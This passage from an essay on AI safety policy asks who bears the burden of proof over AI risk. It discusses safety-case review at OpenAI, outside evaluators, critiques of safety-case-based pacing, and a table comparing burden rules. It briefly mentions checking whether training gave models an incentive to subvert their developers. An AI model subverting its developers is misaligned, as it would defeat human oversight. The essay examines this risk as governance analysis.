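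Someone must also judge whether a party has met its burden of proof. In *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, the business journalist 卜 (Bu) describes how OpenAI reviews the safety case for a training run. A member of another team looks for weaknesses in the case and writes a report, and the team behind the run has to respond. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, any one of whom can veto the run. The company should also have a plan ready to pause every run that depends on the case if a new discovery undermines it.

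All of those judges work for the company whose case they are judging. In November OpenAI also signed agreements with four outside groups. One of them, Apollo Research, will examine specific claims, such as that training gave models no incentive to subvert their developers. But *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a post on thezvi, argues that the agreements fall short of an earlier promise by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to give outside evaluators the same access as employees.

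Even honest judges may never receive a safety argument good enough to evaluate. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable of great harm is safe. He expects companies under pressure to submit confusing arguments that auditors approve anyway, allowing dangerous projects to continue. He also worries that a strict auditor could stop progress for so long that an adversary builds powerful AI first. And a rule that blocks only dangerous releases doesn't prevent thieves from stealing a model before its release. Among other measures, he would prefer fixed limits that take effect without anyone first having to settle whether a model is safe, such as forbidding companies to use any AI model less than six months old for AI research.

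Long (2026), in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, traces the difficulty to a theory that both sides lack. A safety engineer starts by drawing a boundary around the system and specifying the conditions in which people will use it. This is manageable for a braking system, but an AI that can write programs, hire people and copy itself could change both the boundary and the conditions. Long argues that engineers who apply their methods to advanced AI soon face the same scientific problems that agent foundations researchers study. So a developer who accepts the burden of proof in policy must also defend the claim that what a model did in tests shows what it will do in use.

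The formula for doubtful arguments also applies to safety cases. Suppose a company estimates the risk at one in a million, but there is a 5% chance that its safety case is seriously flawed and a 2% chance of disaster if it is. The overall risk is then about one in a thousand. The accelerator whose safety argument Tegmark and Bostrom corrected had run for five years without incident before they noticed the flaw, but the argument had been weaker than its readers thought all along.

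### Where the rules disagree

The table applies each rule to the three positions, with the default rule split in two because people disagree about the default.

| Who bears the burden | Pessimist | Optimist | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whoever asserts | Must show that capable AI will resemble a maximizer with catastrophic goals | Must show that heuristics will persist and be safe | Must identify the step that fails |
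| Whoever is more confident | Heavy burden at 90% | Heavy burden at 1%, light at 30% | Light, unless doubt turns into a low estimate |
| Whoever departs from the default, if alignment is like bug-free software | Light burden | Heavy burden | Must explain why the default is wrong |
| Whoever departs from the default, if AI is like past technologies | Heavy burden | Light burden | Light burden |
| Whoever imposes the risk | None for giving a warning | Must make a safety case if building AI | Must make a safety case if building AI |

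The first two rules both place a substantial burden of proof on a pessimist who puts the probability of doom at 90% and an optimist who puts it at 1%. The default rule gives opposite answers depending on people's starting assumptions, so appealing to it mostly restates the disagreement. It can still be useful if it leads people to name the record they are relying on.

The burden of proof is most disputed for a sceptic who builds AI, such as Amodei at Anthropic. He needs only to identify a specific fault in the pessimists' argument to justify doubting it. But because he trains powerful models, he must also make a case that the training is safe, and he can't do that just by pointing out that the pessimists haven't proved theirs. An optimist who builds nothing has to defend a theory but doesn't need to make a safety case.

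The fourth rule has a limit, because people who demand a pause impose risks too. A delay may postpone medical treatments or, as Westover fears, let an adversary get ahead. Someone who wants governments to stop AI development therefore has to account for those risks, but doesn't have to show that extinction is 90% likely. MIRI could lower its estimate to 20% and still reasonably ask developers for a safety case, and a developer who proved that 90% was far too high would still need to make one.
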